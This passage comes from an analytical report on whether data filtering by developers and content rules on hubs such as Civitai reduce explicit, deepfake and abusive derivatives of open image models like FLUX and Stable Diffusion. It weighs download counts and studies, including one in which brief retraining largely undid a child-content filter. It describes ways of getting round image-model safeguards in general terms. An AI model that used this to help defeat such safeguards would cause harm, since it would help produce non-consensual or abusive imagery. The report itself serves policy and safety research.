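The very low count of eleven restricted-use models doesn't by itself prove that filtering works. As with version 2, the count depends on both how many models people built and what share of them were for restricted uses. If people had built 27 models, 11 would be 41%, the same as the explicit share among SDXL's derivatives on Civitai, and the filter would have made no difference to what people built. If they had built 1,100, the share would be 1%, and the filter might have worked very well.

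The other counts do little to isolate the filter's effect. FLUX has 178 times as many restricted-use models as Stable Diffusion 3.5, and at least 34 times as many LoRAs for all purposes as version 3. General popularity therefore explains most of the gap, leaving a factor of about five at most for the filter and everything else. SDXL and its families have about 1,300 times as many restricted-use models but perhaps only nine times as many LoRAs overall, which leaves a factor of up to 140. These comparisons suggest anything from almost no effect to a very large one, and neither is reliable, because the two studies covered different sites and people who make anime or explicit add-ons may prefer some hubs to others.

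Even an accurate share would be hard to interpret because the people who most wanted explicit images had probably gone elsewhere, as with version 2. Since July 2025, those who stayed have also had a legal reason not to advertise explicit add-ons, and the survey identified models by what their makers advertised. The count of 11 could therefore reflect either effective filtering or a lack of interest in the model.

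## FLUX and its rivals (2024 to 2026)

Seven weeks after Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came out, several of Stable Diffusion's creators released a competitor, FLUX.1, through their new company, Black Forest Labs. People began building on it immediately, although it was apparently weak at explicit content. The company filtered its later models more heavily and disclosed much more about the filtering. FLUX.2, released in November 2025, has been downloaded many times, but people who make sexual and other restricted add-ons have mostly preferred Z-Image, a smaller model that Alibaba released the same week. Some of them were probably avoiding the filtering, but FLUX.2 is also much larger and can do some things without add-ons that other models need them for.

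### A popular model with gaps in its anatomy

Black Forest Labs (2024) launched FLUX.1 on 1 August in three versions. It kept the best, FLUX.1-pro, on paid services. People could download FLUX.1-dev for non-commercial use, or the faster FLUX.1-schnell under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model. Both have 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The company reported that FLUX.1-dev beat Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Stability AI's own paid model in image quality and prompt following. Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Civitai, also led the company's $31 million seed round.

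The launch announcement covers the network's design and rankings but doesn't mention explicit content. The model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, doesn't mention filtering the training data either. It lists forbidden uses, including "non-consensual nudity or illegal pornographic content", so the ban doesn't cover legal pornography.

Even so, at least one developer, the Hugging Face user lodestones, set out in *Chroma* to make a "fully uncensored" derivative of FLUX.1 by "reintroducing missing anatomical concepts". This claim comes from one person promoting a rival version, but it implies that FLUX.1 drew some body parts badly or not at all. Black Forest Labs may have filtered the data without announcing it, but the gap could also come from later training or from captions that never mentioned the anatomy. The company's documents from 2024 do not settle whether FLUX.1 was a filtered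 release.

Whatever its cause, this did not deter users. By October 2024, Hugging Face listed 6,168 add-ons and 214 full retrainings of FLUX.1-dev, according to an archived copy of Black Forest Labs' page for the model, which also showed 1.08 million downloads in a month. The licence did not deter them either, although it ruled out commercial use of the model, as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's did. A ban on commercial use is therefore a poor explanation on its own for the failure of Stability AI's model that summer. The FLUX model card does allow people to sell the images they make, and Civitai's alarm had been over Stability AI's claim to models trained on such images.

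People seem to have wanted FLUX mainly for ordinary pictures. It accounted for more than two-thirds of the LoRAs that Africa and colleagues counted, but only about 9% of the models whose base is known in *Monet*, the survey of models advertised for restricted uses. SDXL and its derivatives accounted for less than a fifth of the LoRAs but 64% of those restricted-use models. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the survey's keywords are skewed towards anime. Still, nearly everyone had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2, whereas FLUX.1 became a favourite for general use, though not for explicit work.

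### What people trained FLUX.1 to draw

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell examined 15,349 derivatives of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face and Civitai. They collected the data around the end of 2024, about five months after FLUX.1's release. They judged from each model's name and description whether its maker meant it to imitate an identifiable person. They classed a model as sexual if its title contained one of seven terms, such as "nsfw", or if it imitated someone who appears in pornography.

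| | FLUX | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives examined | 4,358 | 10,991 |
| Share that imitate a real person | 29% | 7.3% |
| Share classed as sexual | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| Sexual models' share of monthly downloads, Hugging Face | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| Sexual models' share of lifetime downloads, Civitai | 12% | 3.4% |

The largest difference concerns real people. Of the FLUX LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, 44.3% imitated an identifiable person, and 97% of all FLUX models of real people depicted women. Uploads tagged "Celebrity" also jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out. The researchers attribute the jump to FLUX's better pictures and to how cheaply people could customise it.

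A nudity filter does little about this. A developer can remove every nude picture from the training data and still release a model that learns faces easily, because portraits of clothed people pass the filter. The filter might affect whether a model that has learned a person's face can produce sexual images of that person. The study did not test this, since the researchers decided on ethical grounds not to generate any images.

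Leaving out models that imitate real people, people made proportionately fewer sexual models with FLUX than with Stable Diffusion. Of the 208 sexual FLUX models, 130 qualified only because they imitated people who appear in pornography. For Stable Diffusion, 127 of the 411 sexual models also imitated real people. Excluding these leaves 78 sexual models for FLUX, or 1.8%, and 284 for Stable Diffusion, or 2.6%. The sexual category's slightly higher share for FLUX in the table comes from FLUX's popularity for imitating real people.

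Downloads show a different pattern from the number of models. On Hugging Face, sexual FLUX models averaged 4.1 times the downloads of other FLUX models, compared with 2.1 times for Stable Diffusion. On Civitai, the ratios were 2.5 and 1.0. This would be expected if FLUX.1 drew explicit images poorly, because people who wanted them would have had to download something extra, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already produce them. But Hugging Face had only 44 of the sexual FLUX models, so a few popular files or automated downloads could have raised the average there.

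### What the sample left out

The researchers built their sample by searching model names for "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux". The search missed LoRAs whose titles contained only a character's name or mentioned only Pony, including much of the explicit work on SDXL's derivatives. The Stable Diffusion figures therefore understate how much sexual material people made with that family as a whole.

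The name search also found few of the models that imitate real people. Civitai had 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag at the time, but the sample contains only 1,884 models of real people from that site. Makers of FLUX add-ons had good reason to put "Flux" in the title, since most users still had software and add-ons for Stable Diffusion. Makers had much less reason to name the base model in 2023, when nearly everything on Civitai was for Stable Diffusion.

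The researchers also excluded files that few people used. A model needed at least 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face or 250 in total on Civitai, where they counted only LoRAs. FLUX LoRAs had at most five months to reach 250 downloads, while Stable Diffusion LoRAs had up to two years, so the FLUX sample leans towards files that became popular quickly. The researchers excluded the developers' own uploads and compressed copies of the base models, but kept 716 possible duplicates that appeared on both sites.

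These rules could easily explain the small differences in the rows on sexual content. They are less likely to explain the fourfold difference in models of real people, which also appears within Civitai alone (35% against 11%). Part of the reason may be that people who wanted cartoon characters already had Pony and Illustrious, so photographic work made up a larger share of FLUX use.

### Chroma, the unrestricted derivative

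Pony and Illustrious drew characters far better than plain SDXL, so their popularity does not show how much people valued the lack of restrictions. Chroma is a more direct test because its developer promoted it largely as FLUX.1 without the restrictions.

The developer, lodestones, started from FLUX.1-schnell, whose licence permits modification, and cut the model from 12 billion parameters to 8.9 billion by replacing a component of 3.3 billion parameters with one of 250 million. The original component did little more than encode how much noise remained in the picture. The training set was 5 million images of anime, furry art, other artwork and photographs, chosen from a pool of 20 million. In *Chroma1-Base*, lodestones reports that training had used more than 6,000 hours of H100 processor time before it finished, and that an anonymous donor paid for it. The finished model has no safety filter,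 and lodestones asks in the model card that anyone who builds on it add safeguards.

Chroma had far fewer downloads than its parent, FLUX.1-schnell. Its three finished versions had about 16,400 between them in a month in the spring of 2026, according to a listing on Hugging Face. FLUX.1-schnell had 670,000 that March, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1* collection, and 243,000 in July, according to a user's collection (iairose, in *flux*). Chroma therefore had between 2% and 7% as many downloads as FLUX.1-schnell, depending on which of those two months is used.

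The figures are unstable, however. By August, Chroma1-Base alone had 43,404 monthly downloads, 18 times as many as in May. Lodestones had finished the model a year earlier, so the sudden jump may well come from a service or an automated program. If the other two versions stayed at their May level, Chroma's August total was still less than a quarter of FLUX.1-schnell's July total, and close to the 59,191 downloads of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, an official 2025 variant that came with a usage policy and monitoring for misuse.

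Judging by downloads alone, most users of FLUX.1 did not leave for the unrestricted version, Chroma, but downloads may understate Chroma's following. Hugging Face shows no download count for the original Chroma page, where lodestones posted the model during training, although the page apparently has about 1,340 likes. The three finished versions bring the total to about 1,860, compared with 5,320 for Chroma's parent model, FLUX.1-schnell. Some people will have liked more than one Chroma page, so by this measure its following is perhaps a quarter to a third the size of FLUX.1-schnell's. Companies that serve images to customers are likely to download FLUX.1-schnell without liking its page.

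FLUX.1-schnell is also faster, needing only a few rounds of noise removal per picture. The example settings for Chroma1-Base use 40 rounds, each with two noise estimates because there is a negative prompt. Someone with an ordinary graphics card might prefer FLUX.1-schnell even if they disliked its gaps in anatomy. Chroma also has a faster version, Chroma1-Flash, but it had the fewest downloads of the three.

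People who wanted explicit images from FLUX could keep using it and add a small file. This was easier than replacing the model, and it kept their other add-ons working. Around January 2025, the 44 sexual FLUX derivatives that Hawkins and his co-authors found on Hugging Face had about 291,000 downloads a month. That is roughly 18 times Chroma's total in May 2026, although the dates are far apart and some downloads were surely automatic. When people can modify a model this way, counting only those who switch to an unrestricted base model misses most of those who get around the restriction.

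Makers of restricted-use add-ons also mostly stayed with FLUX.1. *Monet* counted 1,844 such add-ons for FLUX.1 and 39 for Chroma, a ratio of about 47 to 1. With SDXL, the unrestricted derivatives had led the original by nearly 10 to 1. Chroma was also unrestricted but attracted few makers, which makes it less likely that Pony and Illustrious succeeded mainly because they lacked restrictions. However, by 2025 people who wanted explicit illustrations already had Pony and Illustrious, each with thousands of add-ons, so Chroma had to compete with them as well as with FLUX.

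### Heavier safeguards in Kontext and FLUX.2

In 2025 Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits pictures that users upload. From a photograph of a real person, such a model can produce non-consensual intimate imagery without an add-on that imitates the victim. The company responded with safeguards that the FLUX.1 card had not mentioned. The card text in NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]* describes several rounds of further training to suppress "certain behaviors and concepts". Before release, outside testers tried to make 21 checkpoints of the model produce abusive images.

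FLUX.2-dev followed on 25 November 2025. Its card, which Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]* reproduces, describes safeguards in both the training data and later training. Black Forest Labs filtered several categories of explicit material out of the data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection charity, to remove known images of child sexual abuse. It then trained the model further to resist requests for sexual images of children or of real people, had outsiders attack the model, and trained it again on what they found. It ran a final test with about 2,800 prompts before the release.

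The licence also requires people who run FLUX.2-dev to use filters, which the company supplies, or check the images by hand. The company may contact known operators at random to verify this. Hugging Face users must accept the conditions before downloading the official files, but Unsloth's copy offers the same weights without that step. Its stated purpose is to let people download the model "without a Hub gate", though the licence terms still apply.

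Black Forest Labs added four smaller models, called FLUX.2 klein, on 15 January 2026. They have 4 or 9 billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* needs about 13 GB of graphics memory. The 9-billion-parameter versions have a non-commercial licence. The 4-billion-parameter versions come under Apache 2.0, and their model card states that nothing in it restricts that licence. Users of these smallest versions therefore have no contractual duty to filter, leaving only the safeguards in the weights.

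### How well the safeguards held in testing

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports tests by Cinder, an outside firm, which ran nearly 4,000 prompts on the five FLUX.2 models and on popular open-weight rivals, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some prompts were direct requests for sexual images of children or real people, and others disguised the request or included photographs. Human reviewers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models produced violating images less than a tenth as often as the rivals, and the klein models did best.

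Black Forest Labs commissioned the test and had a commercial interest in the ranking, but it gives more detail about its methods than Stability AI had about its filters. It also reports that training between the earlier checkpoints and release reduced each model's violations by 77% to 98%. The company lists data filtering as the step before this training, so by its own account, filtering the data left weaknesses that later training had to correct.

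The test measured abusive images, a narrower category than explicit content, so it does not show how well FLUX.2 draws a nude of an imaginary adult. But the company removed "multiple categories of nude and pornographic material" from the training data, whether or not the pictures were lawful, so the model is presumably also less useful to people with lawful reasons to draw nudity.

Cinder's evaluation also could not measure how well the safeguards would hold up if someone trained the model further. The company expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power this takes. A count of what people built gives some indication of whether they tried.

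### FLUX.2 beside Z-Image

Z-Image has 6 billion parameters and came out under the Apache 2.0 licence in the last week of November 2025, within days of FLUX.2-dev. Alibaba had released the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image under the same licence that August. The table gives *Monet*'s counts of restricted-use models as monthly averages from each release to 31 May 2026, when the survey ended.

| Base model | Released | Restricted-use models | Average per month |
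|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | 1,844 | 84 |
| Chroma | 2025 | 39 | 2 to 4 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 148 | 15 |
| FLUX.2 | November 2025 | 116 | 19 |
| Z-Image | November 2025 | 830 | 135 |

Chroma's figure is a range because lodestones published the model in stages. The higher figure is measured from the finished base model in August 2025, and the lower one from the start of that year.

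Makers produced about seven times as many restricted-use models for Z-Image as for FLUX.2 in the same six months. FLUX.2's rate was less than a quarter of FLUX.1's average. These rates are rough averages that hide bursts of interest. Another 1,812 models have no base model listed. If most of them were built on one of the newer base models, the ranking of those newer models could change, but there is no sign that they were.

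General unpopularity explained most of the low counts for Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5, but it is a weaker explanation for FLUX.2-dev. In July 2026, FLUX.2-dev had 841,000 monthly downloads, according to *General Models*, a collection by the Hugging Face user Gatchamn. FLUX.1-dev had 619,718 in the same month. By this measure, the heavily filtered FLUX.2-dev had overtaken its predecessor, whose card describes no filtering.

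Download counts do not show who downloaded the model, though. Services that let customers edit product photographs may download FLUX.2 in large numbers and would welcome its safeguards. Hobbyists, who make most of the add-ons, may account for only a small share of downloads. FLUX.2-dev had 1,920 likes that July, compared with 12,300 for FLUX.1-dev in March, but it had been available for much less time.

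As with Stable Diffusion 3.5, separating these explanations would require a count of ordinary add-ons for each model. Africa and colleagues count ordinary LoRAs, but their total for FLUX combines FLUX.2 with its much older predecessor.

### What size and licence can explain

The size of FLUX.2-dev would have discouraged many hobbyists even without any filtering. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), the model pairs an image network of 32 billion parameters with a text model of 24 billion. At the usual two bytes per parameter, these take up 64 GB and 48 GB, while a high-end home graphics card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 GB. The instructions in *FLUX.2* call for a data-centre processor to run the full model, and offer a compressed version for the RTX 4090 that leaves the text processing to a remote server. Training an add-on generally takes more memory than making a picture. Z-Image's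 network takes up about 12 GB at the same precision.

Alibaba's own models suggest how much size could matter. Z-Image and Qwen-Image have the same licence, yet makers produced restricted-use models for Z-Image, the smaller of the two, at nine times the rate. The gap between Z-Image and FLUX.2 was sevenfold. Quality, speed and timing may also have contributed to the ninefold gap, and Alibaba may not have filtered the two models equally. But if most of that gap came from size, size alone could also have produced the sevenfold one, without any effect from filtering.

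Size and licence cannot fully explain why makers produced restricted-use models more slowly for FLUX.2 than for Z-Image. From mid-January, people could download a FLUX.2 klein model with 4 billion parameters, fewer than Z-Image has, under the same permissive licence. Even if all 116 restricted-use models for FLUX.2 were for klein models, makers would have produced only 26 a month, a fifth of Z-Image's rate.

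Klein came out seven weeks after Z-Image, which gave Z-Image an early lead like the one that may have helped Stable Diffusion 1 against version 2. People may also have preferred Z-Image's pictures.

FLUX.2 also needs fewer add-ons. It can copy a character, object or style from up to 10 reference pictures, and its card includes the line "No need for finetuning". A user who would have trained a LoRA on a cartoon character for FLUX.1 can give FLUX.2 a few pictures of it instead. The survey counts such LoRAs as copyright infringement, so FLUX.2's count could be low partly because people use reference pictures instead of training LoRAs. That switch would reduce ordinary add-ons as well, and it would not mean that people made fewer infringing images.

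FLUX.2-dev's licence probably mattered less. FLUX.1-dev also had a non-commercial licence, and makers still produced 84 restricted-use models a month for the FLUX.1 family. Some makers do earn money from restricted-use models, which gives them a reason to avoid non-commercial terms. *Monet* describes one group of 668 models that promoted a paid custom service with 914 completed orders.

Filtering could still plausibly explain much of the gap between klein and Z-Image. A maker of sexual add-ons would save effort by starting from a model that had been trained on images of nude bodies and had not been trained to avoid generating them. Alibaba was among the companies whose models did worse in Cinder's test, which also supports this explanation, though the evidence comes from a competitor. If klein accounts for all of FLUX.2's models, the counts are consistent with filtering having up to about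 a fivefold effect on the choices of people making restricted add-ons. If klein accounts for only some of them, the effect could be larger. The counts are also consistent with almost no effect, if Z-Image's head start and FLUX.2's reference pictures explain most of the gap.

Even the larger estimate would show where people built restricted-use models, not how many they built overall. Makers who avoided FLUX.2 had a capable alternative from the same week, and they produced 830 models for it in six months. Some of them might otherwise have used FLUX.2, while others would have kept using FLUX.1 or Illustrious.

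### A smaller FLUX in late 2026

On 15 October 2026 the company released a model that removes several of these differences. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes an image network with 5.6 billion parameters, about the size of Z-Image, that runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. The company published a version for further training, and two common toolkits could train LoRAs for it from the first day. The model has a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License.

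In the company's own comparisons, people preferred the new model's pictures to those of larger open-weight rivals, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-Image 2.1 and the 12.9-billion-parameter Krea 2. The new model scored 91 Elo points above the 9-billion-parameter klein model, which means people would choose its pictures over klein's about 63% of the time.

Hobbyists therefore have little reason to reject this model for its size or hardware needs, and perhaps not for its quality. If it has the same safeguards as FLUX.2, a future count of its derivatives would test the effect of filtering better than the comparison with Z-Image. Many ordinary add-ons and few explicit ones would suggest that the filter made the difference. Few of either would suggest that makers had again chosen another model, although both counts would also be lower because this model, like FLUX.2, can copy from up to 10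 reference pictures.

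## Civitai (2025): restrictions imposed by the hub

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, and a month later it banned every model of a real person. These rules applied to everything on the site, from add-ons for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to add-ons for FLUX, whereas a developer's filter affects only one model. Civitai acted mainly under pressure from payment companies, which stopped serving it anyway. Within a day of the April rules, somebody had copied a large number of sexual and other restricted models to an archive site. Activity on Civitai fell over the following months, but the available figures do not show how many people left for other hubs.

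### The April rules and the May ban

The April rules prohibited depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving bodily fluids or diapers, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed most other sexual content and models of real people, but it made those models harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

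In January, the payment processors, the companies that handle card purchases, told the site to remove explicit content entirely or lose its ability to take payments, according to an announcement Civitai (2025) published in October. The April rules fell far short of that demand, and the processors rejected them. Card payments stopped on 23 May, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai told users that the new rules had "opened some doors" but had not changed the processors' decision.

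Civitai announced its ban on depicting real people on 22 May, while it was looking for a replacement. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban to both celebrities and private individuals, even if the picture was innocent. The ban also covered fan art of film characters, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders had a short time to save copies of their files before Civitai removed them.

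The company cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The American law can explain only part of the ban. It requires platforms to have a process for taking down non-consensual intimate images and deepfakes, and gave them until 19 May 2026 to comply, according to Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025). Civitai acted a year before that deadline and removed models as well as images, including images suitable for children. Payments better explain the hurry, since the announcement called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said Civitai had to complete it that week.

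404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a rival hub, also restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of payment processors, though it said the restriction was temporary. People who left Civitai over its rules could therefore face similar ones at another hub.

### Two sites instead of one

In the summer of 2025, Civitai sold Buzz, its site currency, through gift cards and experimented with selling it for cryptocurrency. In August it launched Civitai Green, a view of the site without explicit content, and in October it turned Green into a separate platform that accepted payment cards. On the main site, people could no longer pay for explicit images with the free Buzz they earned through activity. They had to use a different kind, either bought or earned from other users.

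In April 2026, Civitai made civitai.com its safe-for-work site and moved mature content to civitai.red, largely because of pressure from payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in *The creator-first Civitai alternative* that civitai.red accepts only cryptocurrency.

Both sites were still running in November 2026. A model can have a different title, description and cover on each, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). The sites share files, reviews and download counts, so the counts cannot show which site a download came from or how many people prefer the unrestricted site.

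Civitai.red also enforces some developers' restrictions. If a base model's licence forbids mature content, the site's image generator marks the model and everything built on it "SFW only". Civitai had already withdrawn Stability AI's main models from its generator in July 2025 because of that company's new policy.

### A bulk copy on 24 April

*Monet*, the survey of models advertised for restricted uses, recorded more new models in April 2025 than in any other month. An archive site held 61.87% of them, and 78.91% of those were copied from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the new rules. That one day of copying therefore produced about 49% of the month's new records across all eight sites.

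*Monet* calls this a "migration" and suggests that the new rules may have influenced where developers put their models. The timing makes a connection with the rules very likely, but how the archive works suggests that archivists copied the models in bulk, not that thousands of developers moved.

All 8,318 of the archive's models in the survey are copies from other hubs. The researchers traced backup files for 2,099 of them to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which only 424 accounts had uploaded. More than a third of these collections held over 100 model files, and two contained an identical set of 9,982. A few people with a download script could have made most of the copies while the models' makers and users stayed on Civitai. Some of the models may also have been months or years old, since the survey appears to date them by their arrival at the archive.

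The archive's models average 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 for those on Civitai. The archive's totals may include downloads from the original pages, and archivists are more likely to save popular models, so the difference doesn't establish that users followed the models to the archive.

### Why new uploads hardly fell

Makers added 451 restricted-use models to Civitai in April 2025 and 446 in May. Since May is a day longer, the daily rate fell about 4%, from 15.0 to 14.4.

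One reason is that the rules still allowed most of this material. *Monet* compares the hubs' policies and finds that Civitai prohibits or restricts models for explicit anatomy and fetishes, but not those for sexualised poses, camera angles or props. Models for poses, angles and props make up 73% of the whole survey, although some of them also fall into a prohibited group. Most people who made sexual add-ons could therefore keep posting at least some of them.

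The survey may also hide a fall in uploads, because it ran until May 2026 and counted only models that were still available when the researchers searched the hubs. An incest-themed LoRA posted in early April 2025 and deleted by Civitai two weeks later would be missing from the 451. The original April total could have been well above 451, in which case uploads fell more steeply than the figures show. The comparison is good evidence that makers kept posting what Civitai still allowed, but it cannot show what happened to the kinds of model that Civitai banned. It is also weak evidence about the effect of the ban on real people, which came only nine days before the end of May.

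### Signs of lower activity

A count of visitors before and after the changes would be the most useful evidence. LA Weekly reports 23.2 million visits a month by April 2024, which is a year too early, and no comparable figure for late 2025 seems to be public. The available measures are partial and come from Civitai and from two articles by users of the site, *Beyond the Peak* (2025) and *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns*.

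| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images published per month | 6.15 million (March 2025) | 5.50 million (June 2025) | −11% |
| Images generated per day with one maker's add-ons | 245,739 (24 April 2025) | 180,638 (early June 2025) | −26% |
| Users who bought Buzz in the month | 29,500 (April 2025) | 13,800 (September 2025) | −53% |

The first row, from *Beyond the Peak*, covers the whole site but starts in March, an unusual month. On 11 March, Civitai expanded its generator from 200 models to more than 25,000. It later reversed the change because the service kept failing, according to Civitai's *Rollback*. The wider choice of models may have raised March's total, and the failures and reversal could have lowered later totals. The count also excludes private images, so someone who kept making images but stopped publishing them looks the same as someone who left.

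The second row comes from a maker of "slider" LoRAs, which adjust things such as lighting. Its starting figure is from the add-ons' best day, so some decline was likely whatever Civitai did. The article gives the fall as 20%, but its figures work out to 26%. The maker says none of the add-ons broke the new rules. If the rules caused the fall, they also affected people who used permitted models, perhaps because Civitai's stricter filters hid some harmless material.

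Buzz purchases fell the most, but they are the weakest evidence of a reaction to the content rules, because Civitai had stopped accepting cards in the meantime. Some users who were happy with the rules may have stopped buying Buzz when asked to pay with cryptocurrency. The figure also covers only people who paid for services on the site, and those who ran downloaded models at home had little need to buy Buzz.

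*Peaks, Policies, and Patterns* says that several competitors gained users as Civitai's traffic fell, but gives no numbers for them. Some users plausibly moved from Civitai to other hubs, but how many is unknown.

Even if the rules caused the whole 11% fall in published images, most of the activity stayed on Civitai. People had reacted far more strongly to Stable Diffusion 2, but that release took away nudity, familiar styles and their old add-ons at once, while Civitai's users kept nearly all of their models and most kinds of explicit content. Leaving would also have meant giving up their followers and any income from the site. The response to Civitai's rules may therefore have been small only because the rules changed little for most users.

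### Where the models of real people went

The ban on real people was broader, and it did lead users to move files. They re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media reporting cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. That is about 15% of the 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai around the end of 2024. Others may have gone to smaller sites or private collections, and a model's former users may not find it after it moves.

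404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the ban would "significantly hamper" the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time. The evidence is limited and mixed. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a forum where people make such images in *It Takes a Forum*. Mentions of models, add-ons and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they describe as "possible displacement" from Civitai. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so there is no pre-ban level for comparison. June's total is also low partly because it covers only 22 days.

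One forum member complained that July that people had to make their own private replacements for Civitai's celebrity LoRAs, and that those for two women could not be found. A single complaint is weak evidence, but it shows how a ban can send some people elsewhere and still make what they want harder to get.

### How many copies survive a deletion

When a hub deletes a model, a copy often exists elsewhere. *Monet* found that 40.76% of its restricted-use models were copies that one hub had taken from another. The archive site accounts for 85% of these copies. Without it, the share drops to 9% (1,442 of the remaining 15,629 models). Most of the hubs seem to copy models to enlarge their catalogues, whereas the archive began as a way to preserve what other sites remove.

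Some makers also link to copies of their models on other hubs. About 9% of the models in the survey have such a link in their descriptions, and nearly half of those links lead to Civitai. These links keep a model available if one site deletes it, but they are also ordinary advertising.

*Monet* reports that 11.99% of models were still available through the archive after a ban on their original site. It describes this in one place as a share of the archive's models, which would be about 1,000 models, and in another as a share of all the models surveyed, which would be about 2,900. On either reading, most of the archive's models were not there because of a ban. Removals are much more common among models that people share for abuse. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found that the original site had deleted 63% of the models that members of one forum shared through an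 archive.

Deleting a model from the hub has an effect even when copies survive elsewhere. The model disappears from the hub's search results and recommendations, and people can no longer use it in the hub's generator. To use an archived copy, they have to know it exists and usually have to run it themselves, which deters casual visitors much more than experienced users with good graphics cards.

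### Whom a filter reaches and whom a hub reaches

*Video Deepfake Abuse* describes developers and model hubs as the two bottlenecks through which image and video models reach the public. Each is a bottleneck for a partly different group of people.

A developer's filter applies to everyone who uses that model, including people who run it offline and have never visited a hub. It works without moderators, and a change of policy or ownership cannot remove it from copies people already have. But it does not apply to older or rival models, which for FLUX.2 include Illustrious and Z-Image.

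A hub's rule covers all these model families at once. A hub can also act years after a model's release, and it can remove add-ons that imitate real people. A nudity filter hardly affects those add-ons.

A hub's rules most affect the people who depend on it: newcomers who choose from whatever the front page offers, people who generate pictures on the site because they lack a suitable graphics card, and makers who want an audience or an income. Payment companies have even more influence over the last two groups, and can put the same pressure on several hubs. Someone who trains a LoRA at home on photographs of a neighbour needs only a base model. A ban on sharing models of real people therefore protects celebrities more than private individuals, because celebrities are the people whose likenesses strangers want to download ready-made.

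After more than two years of downloads from Civitai, many people already had an unrestricted checkpoint and a folder of add-ons, so a new filter or rule did not affect them.

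## Whether filtering survives retraining

People without an unrestricted model can make one by training a filtered model further. In the most direct test so far, 16 minutes of retraining undid most of a filter's effect, and methods designed to resist retraining are still at an early stage. But retraining takes some effort, and people can avoid it by choosing a model that doesn't need it. Many chose Wan, a video model that became the favourite for explicit material even though its developer had reported filtering such content out.

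### Filling a gap in what a model has learned

Filtering the training data leaves a gap in what a model has learned, but nothing in the weights prevents the model from filling that gap later. Retraining repeats the original procedure with new pictures. A model trained without nudes has still learned about skin, lighting, poses and the outline of a clothed body, so it only has to learn what is missing.

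In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu and colleagues measure the difficulty of misusing a model by the time it takes:

T = t₁ + t₂ · Q

Here t₁ is the time needed to retrain the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of pictures a person must generate for a 95% chance of getting what they want. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can usually prevent retraining, so its filter only has to make Q very large. Users can retrain an open-weight model to lower Q again, so its protection depends on how long retraining takes. The researchers argue that retraining such a model should take about as much effort as training a new one from scratch.

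If removing the filter cost roughly $600,000, as training the first Stable Diffusion did, almost no one would do it. If it took a skilled hobbyist a week of retraining, most individuals would be deterred, but a community would not, because one person could do the work and share the file. Everyone else could then download it with almost no effort. If retraining took minutes, the filter would mainly affect people who use the model as released and never look for an add-on.

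### A test with a harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues tested one of Mostaque's two options, leaving children out of the training data. They trained the image network of Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch, with and without the filter, on two public collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million pictures containing faces. Producing abusive images of children would have been illegal and unethical, so they asked the models for a child wearing glasses, which also combines a subject that the filter removes with one that stays in the data. Human raters judged the results.

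The researchers compared more than 20 automatic detectors. The best caught 93.9% of the pictures of children in a hand-labelled sample, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On the larger collection, the filter they used caught about 87% of the pictures of children, which left an estimated 519,000 in the training data.

Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. The filtered model, trained on the smaller collection, needed 12 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success, while the model trained on the larger collection needed 9. If each picture succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, so 12 tries imply that between 22% and 24% of the filtered model's pictures succeeded.

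The researchers then retrained the filtered models for 16 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the model trained on the smaller collection needed only one more try than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other model needed no more than its counterpart. They concluded that current filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models".

Retraining removed only part of the filter's effect. The children drawn by the filtered models looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. Retraining lowered the average to 11.3 for the smaller collection and 9.9 for the larger. Longer retraining might have removed the rest of the effect, but the researchers did not report testing this.

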